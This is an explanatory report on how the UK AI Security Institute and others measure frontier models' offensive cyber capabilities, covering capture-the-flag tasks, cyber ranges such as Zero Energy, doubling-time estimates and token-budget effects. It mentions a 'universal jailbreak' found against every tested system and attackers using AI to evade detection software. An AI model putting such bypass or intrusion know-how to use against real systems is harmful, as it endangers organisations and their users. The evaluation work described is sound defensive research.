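# Continuous monitoring of frontier AI models for cyber risk

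## What does it mean to monitor an AI model for cyber risk?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were both frontier models in 2026. Frontier models can read and write code, and a model that can find a fault in a program can help defenders repair it or help attackers break in. Security specialists call a fault that attackers can use this way a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it an exploit.

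Monitoring a model for cyber risk means repeatedly measuring its cyber skills and watching how people use them. Much of the published evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested frontier models since November 2023. Developers such as Google DeepMind also run tests, as do independent research groups.

### How evaluators test a model

A cyber capability evaluation is a controlled test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In the simplest kind, evaluators ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. AISI has used this technique for quick assessments. The score measures what a model can recall about hacking rather than how well it can hack. It is also hard to write realistic questions that a model cannot answer from memory, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in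 the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*.

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) test practical skill. A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle in which the author hides a string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a system. Exploiting the weakness reveals the flag, and a program can check the answer. The format comes from human competitions, and *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions.

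In one hard capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, contestants received 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing program, and had to recover the secret key. The program masked the key with random noise, but the noise was slightly biased, with about 42% ones and 58% zeros. A single observation of a key bit reveals almost nothing because the bias is so small, but the 19 messages yield 760 observations of each bit. About 319 of these should be ones if the key bit is 0, and about 441 if it is 1. Chance typically shifts either count by only about 14, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. GPT-5 found the flaw and recovered the key in 35 minutes. Of 368 human teams, 32 solved the puzzle.

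A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. In an early exercise, AISI (2024) gave models a Python interpreter, a command line and the ability to edit files. Evaluators also limit each attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 turns of one command each, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental solved 11 of their 50 challenges. Other evaluators set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one run. The scaffold and the limit both affect the score. Finding the set-up that brings out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

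Even a difficult CTF tests one or a few skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out such an attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", which runs from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

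AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's designers did not plant a way to break in, so a model has to find one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a machine with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. It must obtain the scrambled form in which Windows stores the password of the research network's chief administrator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this in every completed run.

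Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. They most directly address the worry that AI will turn amateurs into competent attackers. AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy, where the models worked alone.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Developers use safeguards to limit misuse of their models. They train a model to refuse malicious requests, run separate programs (classifiers) that catch harmful exchanges, and ban abusive accounts. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and it notes that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public uses them.

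Evaluators test with safeguards off because, when a model refuses to write an exploit, they can't tell whether it could have written one. Safeguards can also be bypassed. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A test with safeguards off therefore approximates what an attacker gets after bypassing them. AISI separately measures how much effort the bypass takes.

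### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do under given test conditions. Risk concerns harm in the world, and it depends on capability but also on who has access to the model, which safeguards hold, and how well the targets are defended. Risk can therefore change while the model's capability, and so its score on a capture-the-flag (CTF) test, stays the same. For example, risk falls if the developer restricts the model to vetted security firms and rises if someone steals the model and publishes it.

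Mythos Preview completed a cyber range called "The Last Ones" in AISI's evaluation. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks to which an attacker had already gained access. It did not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the range had no defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms.

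Zero Energy closed part of that gap by encrypting or signing internal traffic and running software on the machines that looks for malicious activity. It still had no security team to respond, and Help Net Security adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Some differences between a range and the real world may therefore make the range harder.

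In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI on what an attacker would still have to do to turn a test result into a real attack: deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, get into the target network, and avoid or outrun whoever is watching it. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* makes a similar point about defence, cautioning that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

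Rodriguez and colleagues propose using cost to link a model's capabilities to risk. Finding a previously unknown vulnerability can take an expert months, and that expense has kept many attackers out. They think the main danger is that AI makes such stages of an attack cheap. They would track this much as statisticians track inflation, by taking a "basket" of typical attacks and estimating how much a given model lowers the cost of each stage. A model that finds vulnerabilities no better than a human expert, but does it for a few dollars, would score high on this measure even though it would barely register on a measure of skill.

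### Three activities that share the name "monitoring"

Capability monitoring is repeated testing of models to see what they could do. It can give warning before an attack happens, but it cannot show whether one is under way.

Use monitoring means observing what people use deployed models for. Google's threat analysts, for example, catalogued more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues analysed for their framework. The attackers researched published vulnerabilities, made fraudulent business emails more persuasive, and studied how detection software works in order to evade it. This monitoring shows real behaviour, but only after it has begun, and it works best for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can see the requests. The developer has no such record when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

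Companies also monitor their own networks for signs of intrusion, and Haigh's advice to organisations after Zero Energy included doing this continuously. Such monitoring strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, but it reveals little about AI models, because a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or a model stole it. When people call for continuous monitoring of frontier models, they mean capability monitoring, use monitoring or both. Capability monitoring is only loosely "continuous", since in practice the tests are run in rounds.

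### From a test before release to repeated tests

Governments began with the idea of testing AI models before release. AISI recalls that companies agreed to this at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, set out to put it into practice. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, pre-deployment testing would concentrate on two areas of misuse: offensive cyber capability, and chemistry and biology.

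A one-off assessment informs the decision whether to release a particular model and with which safeguards. Before release is the best time to assess a model because outsiders don't have it yet and the developer can still hold it back. Ongoing assessment means revisiting that decision after release and assessing other models too, including ones that no developer submitted for testing.

AISI has tested models both before and after their release. According to its *Fourth progress report*, its first published exercise covered models that were already public in April 2024. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

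The tests changed most. AISI began by probing models in conversation and then moved to CTFs. It worried that the models might have been trained on published puzzles, so it had experts write ten private ones for the 2024 exercise. By February 2025 AISI was building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that adapted public CTFs were too simple and unrealistic, and that they represented defensive monitoring poorly. In late 2023 the best models had completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which suit a person with under a year's experience. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of expert-level tasks, and AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. Zero Energy came out of the effort to build harder ranges and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI said it was solved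 the first time it was used (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

### The case for ongoing monitoring

The argument that one test before release is not enough rests on four premises:

1. The frontier moves fast.
2. The measured ability of a given model changes after its test.
3. Capability spreads to models that nobody controls.
4. Countermeasures take time to build.

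AISI has published material on all four, though in separate documents. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. AISI says it tracks this rate to help governments prepare. It also found that the same model scored almost ten percentage points higher on a set of cyber tasks after two weeks of work on the scaffold. AISI has also observed that the cost of developing a model with a fixed level of ability tends to fall quickly, so more developers can afford to build one.

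Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but they still called for "ongoing capability evaluations" and better defences because they expected the possible attacks to change as models advanced. Reworr and colleagues at Palisade Research recommend standing teams that continuously test frontier systems, which they would prioritise over building government-owned frontier models. They also want limits on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall such a model after its release. All three groups run evaluations themselves, so their agreement that more are needed counts for less than the reasons they give.

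The fast pace of frontier development, taken alone, justifies only testing each new model before release, which is the one-off system applied more often. The second premise is needed to justify retesting a model that has already passed. The spread of capability is a reason to test models whose developers never requested testing, and to measure how far those models trail the leading ones. Because countermeasures take time, defenders need test results before the first attack.

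AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the point when defenders know of a capability, or anticipate it, and the point when malicious actors can make practical use of it. Some rough arithmetic shows why the timing of tests matters to it. Suppose an open-weight model matches a frontier model's cyber skill $L$ months after the frontier model appears, and evaluators recognise that skill $d$ months after the same date. Defenders then have

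$$L - d$$

months to prepare before the skill is available to anyone with suitable hardware. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With $L$ in that range, evaluators who recognise a skill on release day leave defenders four to seven months, and evaluators who are three months late leave them one to four. That is the generous version of the sum, because it assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold in the meantime.

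## How fast are cyber capabilities rising?

According to AISI, no model could complete any of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview was solving most of them. These success rates show that models are improving, but they are a poor measure of how fast, because they cannot exceed 100% and a ten-point gain on one set of tasks may take far more skill than the same gain on another. To measure the pace, AISI instead uses the time a human expert would need for the same work.

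### How AISI calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI calculates time horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a collection of self-contained tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

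Models then attempt the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens each. They tend to do worse as tasks get longer, and the length at which the success rate drops to 80% is the model's 80% time horizon. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. AISI would therefore expect Sonnet 4.5 to succeed four times out of five at a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, if the task resembles those in the suite. The model itself may take much more or much less time than the expert. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

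Finally, AISI takes the models that were the most capable of their time and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. If the best horizon is $H_0$ at the outset and doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}.$$

The doubling time, $D$, is the number of interest. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and warns against treating it as a prediction or a fixed law.

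### Two revisions in six months

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. In December the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed the figure among the headline findings of AISI's trends report. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

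AISI published the 4.7-month estimate in May 2026, nearly halving the official figure within about two months of that figure's publication. In the same post, it reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already substantially exceeded both trends.

The estimates look closer together than they are, because growth compounds. Over twelve months they imply the following:

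| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 5.3- to 7.6-fold |
| METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 8-fold |

METR is a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. AISI calculated the two METR figures from METR's published results.

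A rough calculation shows how far the new models exceeded the trend. If the horizon had started at Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 and doubled every 4.7 months, it would still have been under an hour in May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview was completing all the tasks in the suite that take an expert eight hours or more, in every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on AISI's curve, so the true gap could be smaller, but the curve would have to be about nine times higher than this estimate to close it.

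### Why nobody has a reliable figure for the newest models

AISI did not calculate a third doubling time from the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and its list of posts showed no newer estimate as of mid-November 2026. One reason is that the suite has too few tasks hard enough to find these models' limits. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap.

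To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, evaluators need tasks that the model sometimes fails. If it passes nearly everything, a horizon slightly beyond the longest task fits the data about as well as one many times longer. Because of this problem, called saturation, AISI attaches very large upper error bars to its estimates for both models. Both beat the old trend, but the tests can't determine by how much.

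The reliance on six long tasks also weakens the older estimates, though less severely. Another six might have suited the models better or worse. AISI has few human timings for these tasks, and other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. The curve also rests on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that the estimate doesn't depend on one unusual result, but the check can't detect a bias in the tasks, because every model faced the same ones.

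METR used a different set of tasks and found a doubling time close to AISI's, so it is unlikely that some peculiarity of AISI's puzzles produced the whole trend. The agreement is weaker support for claims about attacks on real networks, which neither set of tasks measures directly.

The budget of 2.5 million tokens is another source of bias. It probably makes growth look slower than a generous budget would, because recent models gain disproportionately from extra tokens and so are held back the most by the cap. AISI keeps the budget low and the scaffold simple so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models also succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them at all. In a later post, AISI reported that raising such caps changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so a doubling time should be quoted with its token budget.

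### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real intrusion than the narrow suite is, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on them, 40 times the narrow suite's budget. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

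The second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Such systems run physical equipment, so a successful attack could do more than expose data. Mythos Preview failed this range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

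In May AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The same checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Models completed both ranges within about a month of first completing either. AISI could not calculate a time horizon from only two ranges, and both simulated small networks that nobody was defending.

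### Zero Energy

AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on a second-hand summary, reports that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

The simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate administrative domains, and its administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. AISI told the models what they had to obtain and gave them no hints on how to get it. Help Net Security and Mathur report these results:

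| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Headlines gave the fastest time, but the median is a better guide to what a run usually takes.

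A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not prove that a model never fails. This uncertainty is too small to affect the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July.

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their success rates are identical. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, was nearly three times as fast as the earlier Astra model, which it began rolling out in September, at about 40% of the cost. Tracking the cost of an attack, as Rodriguez and colleagues propose, would have shown this improvement even if a test recorded only success or failure.

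AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of greater autonomous problem-solving. The test may explain part of the difference, because The Last Ones contains a deliberate route to the goal, so a model has less need to do original research. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers also said the findings support the conclusion that both models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

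AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### How far the flaws in Zero Energy weaken the result

The most serious flaw is the models' starting position. AISI meant them to start outside the company's protected systems and break into its outward-facing machines first. Because of the misconfigured router, they could reach protected internal services immediately, though still without a login. AISI's own review of the range had missed the fault, according to Diario TI. Security testers call starting with access to the inside of a network "assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models could do from within a hardened network, but not that they could have got in. AISI plans to correct the fault, isolate the network better and test models from both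 outside and inside, Mathur reports.

Several defences were also missing. Neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, or how far they would get once defenders started shutting them out. AISI had turned off some Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, because they worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

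The effect of other differences from a real company is harder to judge. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. It also has no real users or accumulation of old systems, which may have made the range harder, because careless employees and forgotten servers give attackers openings. AISI ran every test without internet access, so the models could not look anything up. It also set a narrow objective that did not include stealing data or disrupting the business.

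The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable in part, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve performance. But the router fault made the exercise easier than AISI had designed it to be, so results that depended on the fault are not a conservative estimate of what the models could do without it.

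The flaws limit what Zero Energy can show about real networks, but they affect the comparison between models less. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the test that both Astra models later solved every time, and the flaws do not explain that difference. By December, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on the range, and it expects to test other developers' models later.

A separate evaluation found a similar gap without using Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days (vulnerabilities previously unknown to the software's makers) that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, including some in widely deployed software and mobile systems. Its successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token for both models. AISI's router fault did not affect these findings because the vulnerabilities were in real products.

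### A steady trend or a break from it?

Some observers think this should not have been a surprise. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee in June that the latest models' cyber skills followed a longstanding trend. He is executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

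Meserole first cites a forecast from early 2025, in which a group of researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos Preview, which Meserole considers only slightly above the projection. The forecast was good, but scores near 100% can make large improvements look small. Going from 80% to 93% cut the failure rate from 20% to 7%, or by about two-thirds, within a few months. The same scores therefore fit either steady progress or a sudden jump, and the test measures skill at writing software rather than attacking it.

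He also points to vulnerabilities that AI has found in real software. An AI agent found and patched one in the SQLite database in 2024, during a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found roughly 20 by that summer. These cases show that AI could already find such vulnerabilities before 2026. They can't establish a constant rate of growth, because different teams searched different software with different tools and amounts of effort.

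METR's results better support Meserole's view. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time for software tasks only slightly, from 4.2 to 4 months. A complete break from earlier progress would probably have changed the trend more, although one model has limited influence on a fitted curve.

Cyber ranges can also make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps and succeeds at each independently with probability $p$. It finishes the whole attack with probability $p^{32}$, which is about 3% when $p$ is 0.90 and about 72% when $p$ is 0.99. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but a moderate gain in reliability at each step can take a model from almost always failing to often succeeding. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but never finished, while a model that averaged six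 more steps finished three times in ten. A score of zero, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's on Zero Energy, does not measure how close the model came to finishing.

AISI's own surprise is hard to explain if capabilities are rising at a steady exponential rate. The institute knew about the exponential trend, had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time and expected further progress. Yet in 2026 capabilities advanced faster than its forecasts, even though it revised them upward all year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI fits exponential curves to the data, so its surprise can't be explained by the common tendency to think in straight lines. Haigh, of the NCSC, likewise called the completion of Zero Energy a "shift" in offensive capability, Anews reports.

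AISI had forecast how long the Zero Energy range would remain unsolved as designed, but the models solved a version with an unintended way past its first barrier, which weakens the failed prediction as evidence. The May results do not have this problem, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the 4.7-month trend on AISI's ordinary tasks, under the same token cap as their predecessors. At the time, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. GPT-6 Astra's results a few months later make an isolated jump less likely, but AISI has not put them on the same scale.

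Meserole therefore has good grounds for saying that policymakers should have expected rapid progress. His stronger claim, that capabilities remained on trend, already fit poorly with AISI's cyber results when he testified, six months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. The evidence now favours a period of faster growth in 2026, but doesn't show whether it will last. AISI's statement in The Straits Times that there is "currently no evidence" of a coming slowdown is compatible with this, but it is not a forecast of continued acceleration.

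Even at a steady doubling time of four months, an evaluator who tests frontier models once a year will find the time horizon eight times as long as at the previous test. A faster trend would make the increase larger, but evaluators cannot measure it until they have tasks that the newest models sometimes fail. Meserole agrees with AISI on this point. He told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks were approaching saturation, and Mythos Preview had already completed every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark.

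## Why can an assessment of the same model go out of date?

A test result applies to a model in a particular set-up, and most of the set-up can change afterwards. The developer may continue training the model and replace it with a later version. Outsiders may train it further if they can get its parameters. Even if nobody changes the parameters, users can give the model more tokens, a better scaffold or new tools. The evidence is strongest for token budgets and weakest for tools.

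### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Developers save checkpoints as training proceeds, and a single product name can cover several of them. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber ranges:

| Range | First checkpoint, reported April 2026 | Later checkpoint, reported May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | unsolved | 3 of 10 |

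On The Last Ones the success rate doubled, but ten attempts is a small sample. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were in fact equally good. Between them they succeeded nine times in 20 attempts. If those nine successes fell at random across the attempts, the later checkpoint would get six or more of them with probability

$$\frac{\binom{9}{6}\binom{11}{4}+\binom{9}{7}\binom{11}{3}+\binom{9}{8}\binom{11}{2}+\binom{9}{9}\binom{11}{1}}{\binom{20}{10}}=\frac{34{,}166}{184{,}756}\approx 0.185.$$

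An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons. Evaluators would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

The later checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower show, without any comparison of rates, that it can solve this range, but they don't show that the first checkpoint couldn't. AISI's April post does not state how many attempts the first checkpoint made, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, lists all other models at 0 of 10. If the first checkpoint also failed ten times, its true success rate could still have been about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten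 times in a row about one time in twenty. For Cooling Tower alone, 0 completions against 3 gives a p-value of 0.21. An exact test that combines the two ranges gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but does not meet the usual 0.05 standard.

Epoch AI's own comparison supports the same conclusion. It merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put the later checkpoint about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, and the first checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so the two versions of one model may have been about four months of ordinary progress apart. The index includes AISI's ranges, so it is only partly independent of the results above.

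Epoch AI also reports that the weaker version was an early internal checkpoint. The stronger one went to the companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first published assessment was already out of date when it appeared, because it described a weaker model than the one those companies had.

AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". That is probably right about Mythos Preview, but a score can also change without any change in the model. AISI put Mythos Preview at 73% on its expert-level tasks in April and later at 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and within weeks AISI's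 figure was 3 of 10. Extra runs or a revised set of tasks could explain differences of this size.

### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators lost little by capping the tokens a model could use. Models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI and the security-testing company Irregular tested whether this was still true in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026). Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also let the models condense the earlier part of a run so they could continue once their working memory filled up.

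The newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. With a budget of $B$ tokens, the success rate is roughly

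$$s(B)\approx a+b\log_2 B,$$

where $b$ is the gain per doubling. To illustrate what a low cap can hide, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so $b$ is about 5.4 percentage points. Another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, if the relationship held that far, which the study did not test.

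Finding a model's ceiling can therefore be expensive, but the runs in this study were not. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. It proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. Its lowest value is an estimate of what an attacker would have to pay, although a model may still solve more tasks at a higher budget.

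AISI acknowledges that the samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It returned to the question in July with data from 11 frontier models. *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens needed for a task grow with the time a human would need, roughly as a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person eight times as long would take a model about four to eight times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that most resemble a real intrusion. No model completed The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens.

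Time horizons also depend heavily on the token budget. AISI estimates that the frontier's 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. At AISI's earlier rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, new models would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold increase (2.8 doublings). The 2-hour estimate seems low given Mythos Preview's perfect record on eight-hour tasks under the same cap, and AISI does not explain the discrepancy. The July estimates are therefore more useful for comparing budgets than for measuring the best model's capability.

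For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by three-eighths, for example from 4 months to 2.5. An old testing protocol therefore understates each new generation of models by more than the last.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which extra tokens stop helping. They had data on ten models attempting 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, five times each. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, though a model counted as improving if it gained as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

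On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one. AISI had found that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at the same limit, so the two checkpoints may differ in how much a bigger token budget would help them, as well as in their scores.

Extra tokens don't help on every task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled an already large budget of 16 million tokens and gained 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. The cyber tests also told models whether they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

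Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by using a large budget the first time, but the budget that attackers can afford will change. If the price per token halves, the same money buys twice as many tokens, and on AISI's rough relationship the success rate rises by another $b$ points. A price cut alone can therefore make an assessment out of date if it found an attack possible but too expensive for most criminals.

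### Better scaffolds and further training by outsiders

AISI's gain of almost ten percentage points took specialists two weeks of scaffold work, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker with few skills and little money could do. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that case in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They let a fairly small open-weight model improve its own performance on puzzles from a high-school hacking competition, with no help from an expert or a stronger model.

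The researchers tried five ways to improve the model's performance, and all of them helped: allowing more attempts, allowing longer attempts, having the model revise its instructions after a failure, having it redesign its scaffold, and training it on a few dozen of its own successful runs. The best approach used less than $36 of computing time and raised the success rate from 58% to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because the model can recognise success by whether the flag appears, so it can identify which changes worked without outside help.

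Part of the gain arises because the baseline is the success rate of a single attempt, while the best approach could try repeatedly. An attacker can realistically retry on a private copy of a program, but a live system may lock the account or raise an alarm after a few failures. Wei and colleagues drew this distinction and found that small budgets raised the success rate much less when the attacker had only one try.

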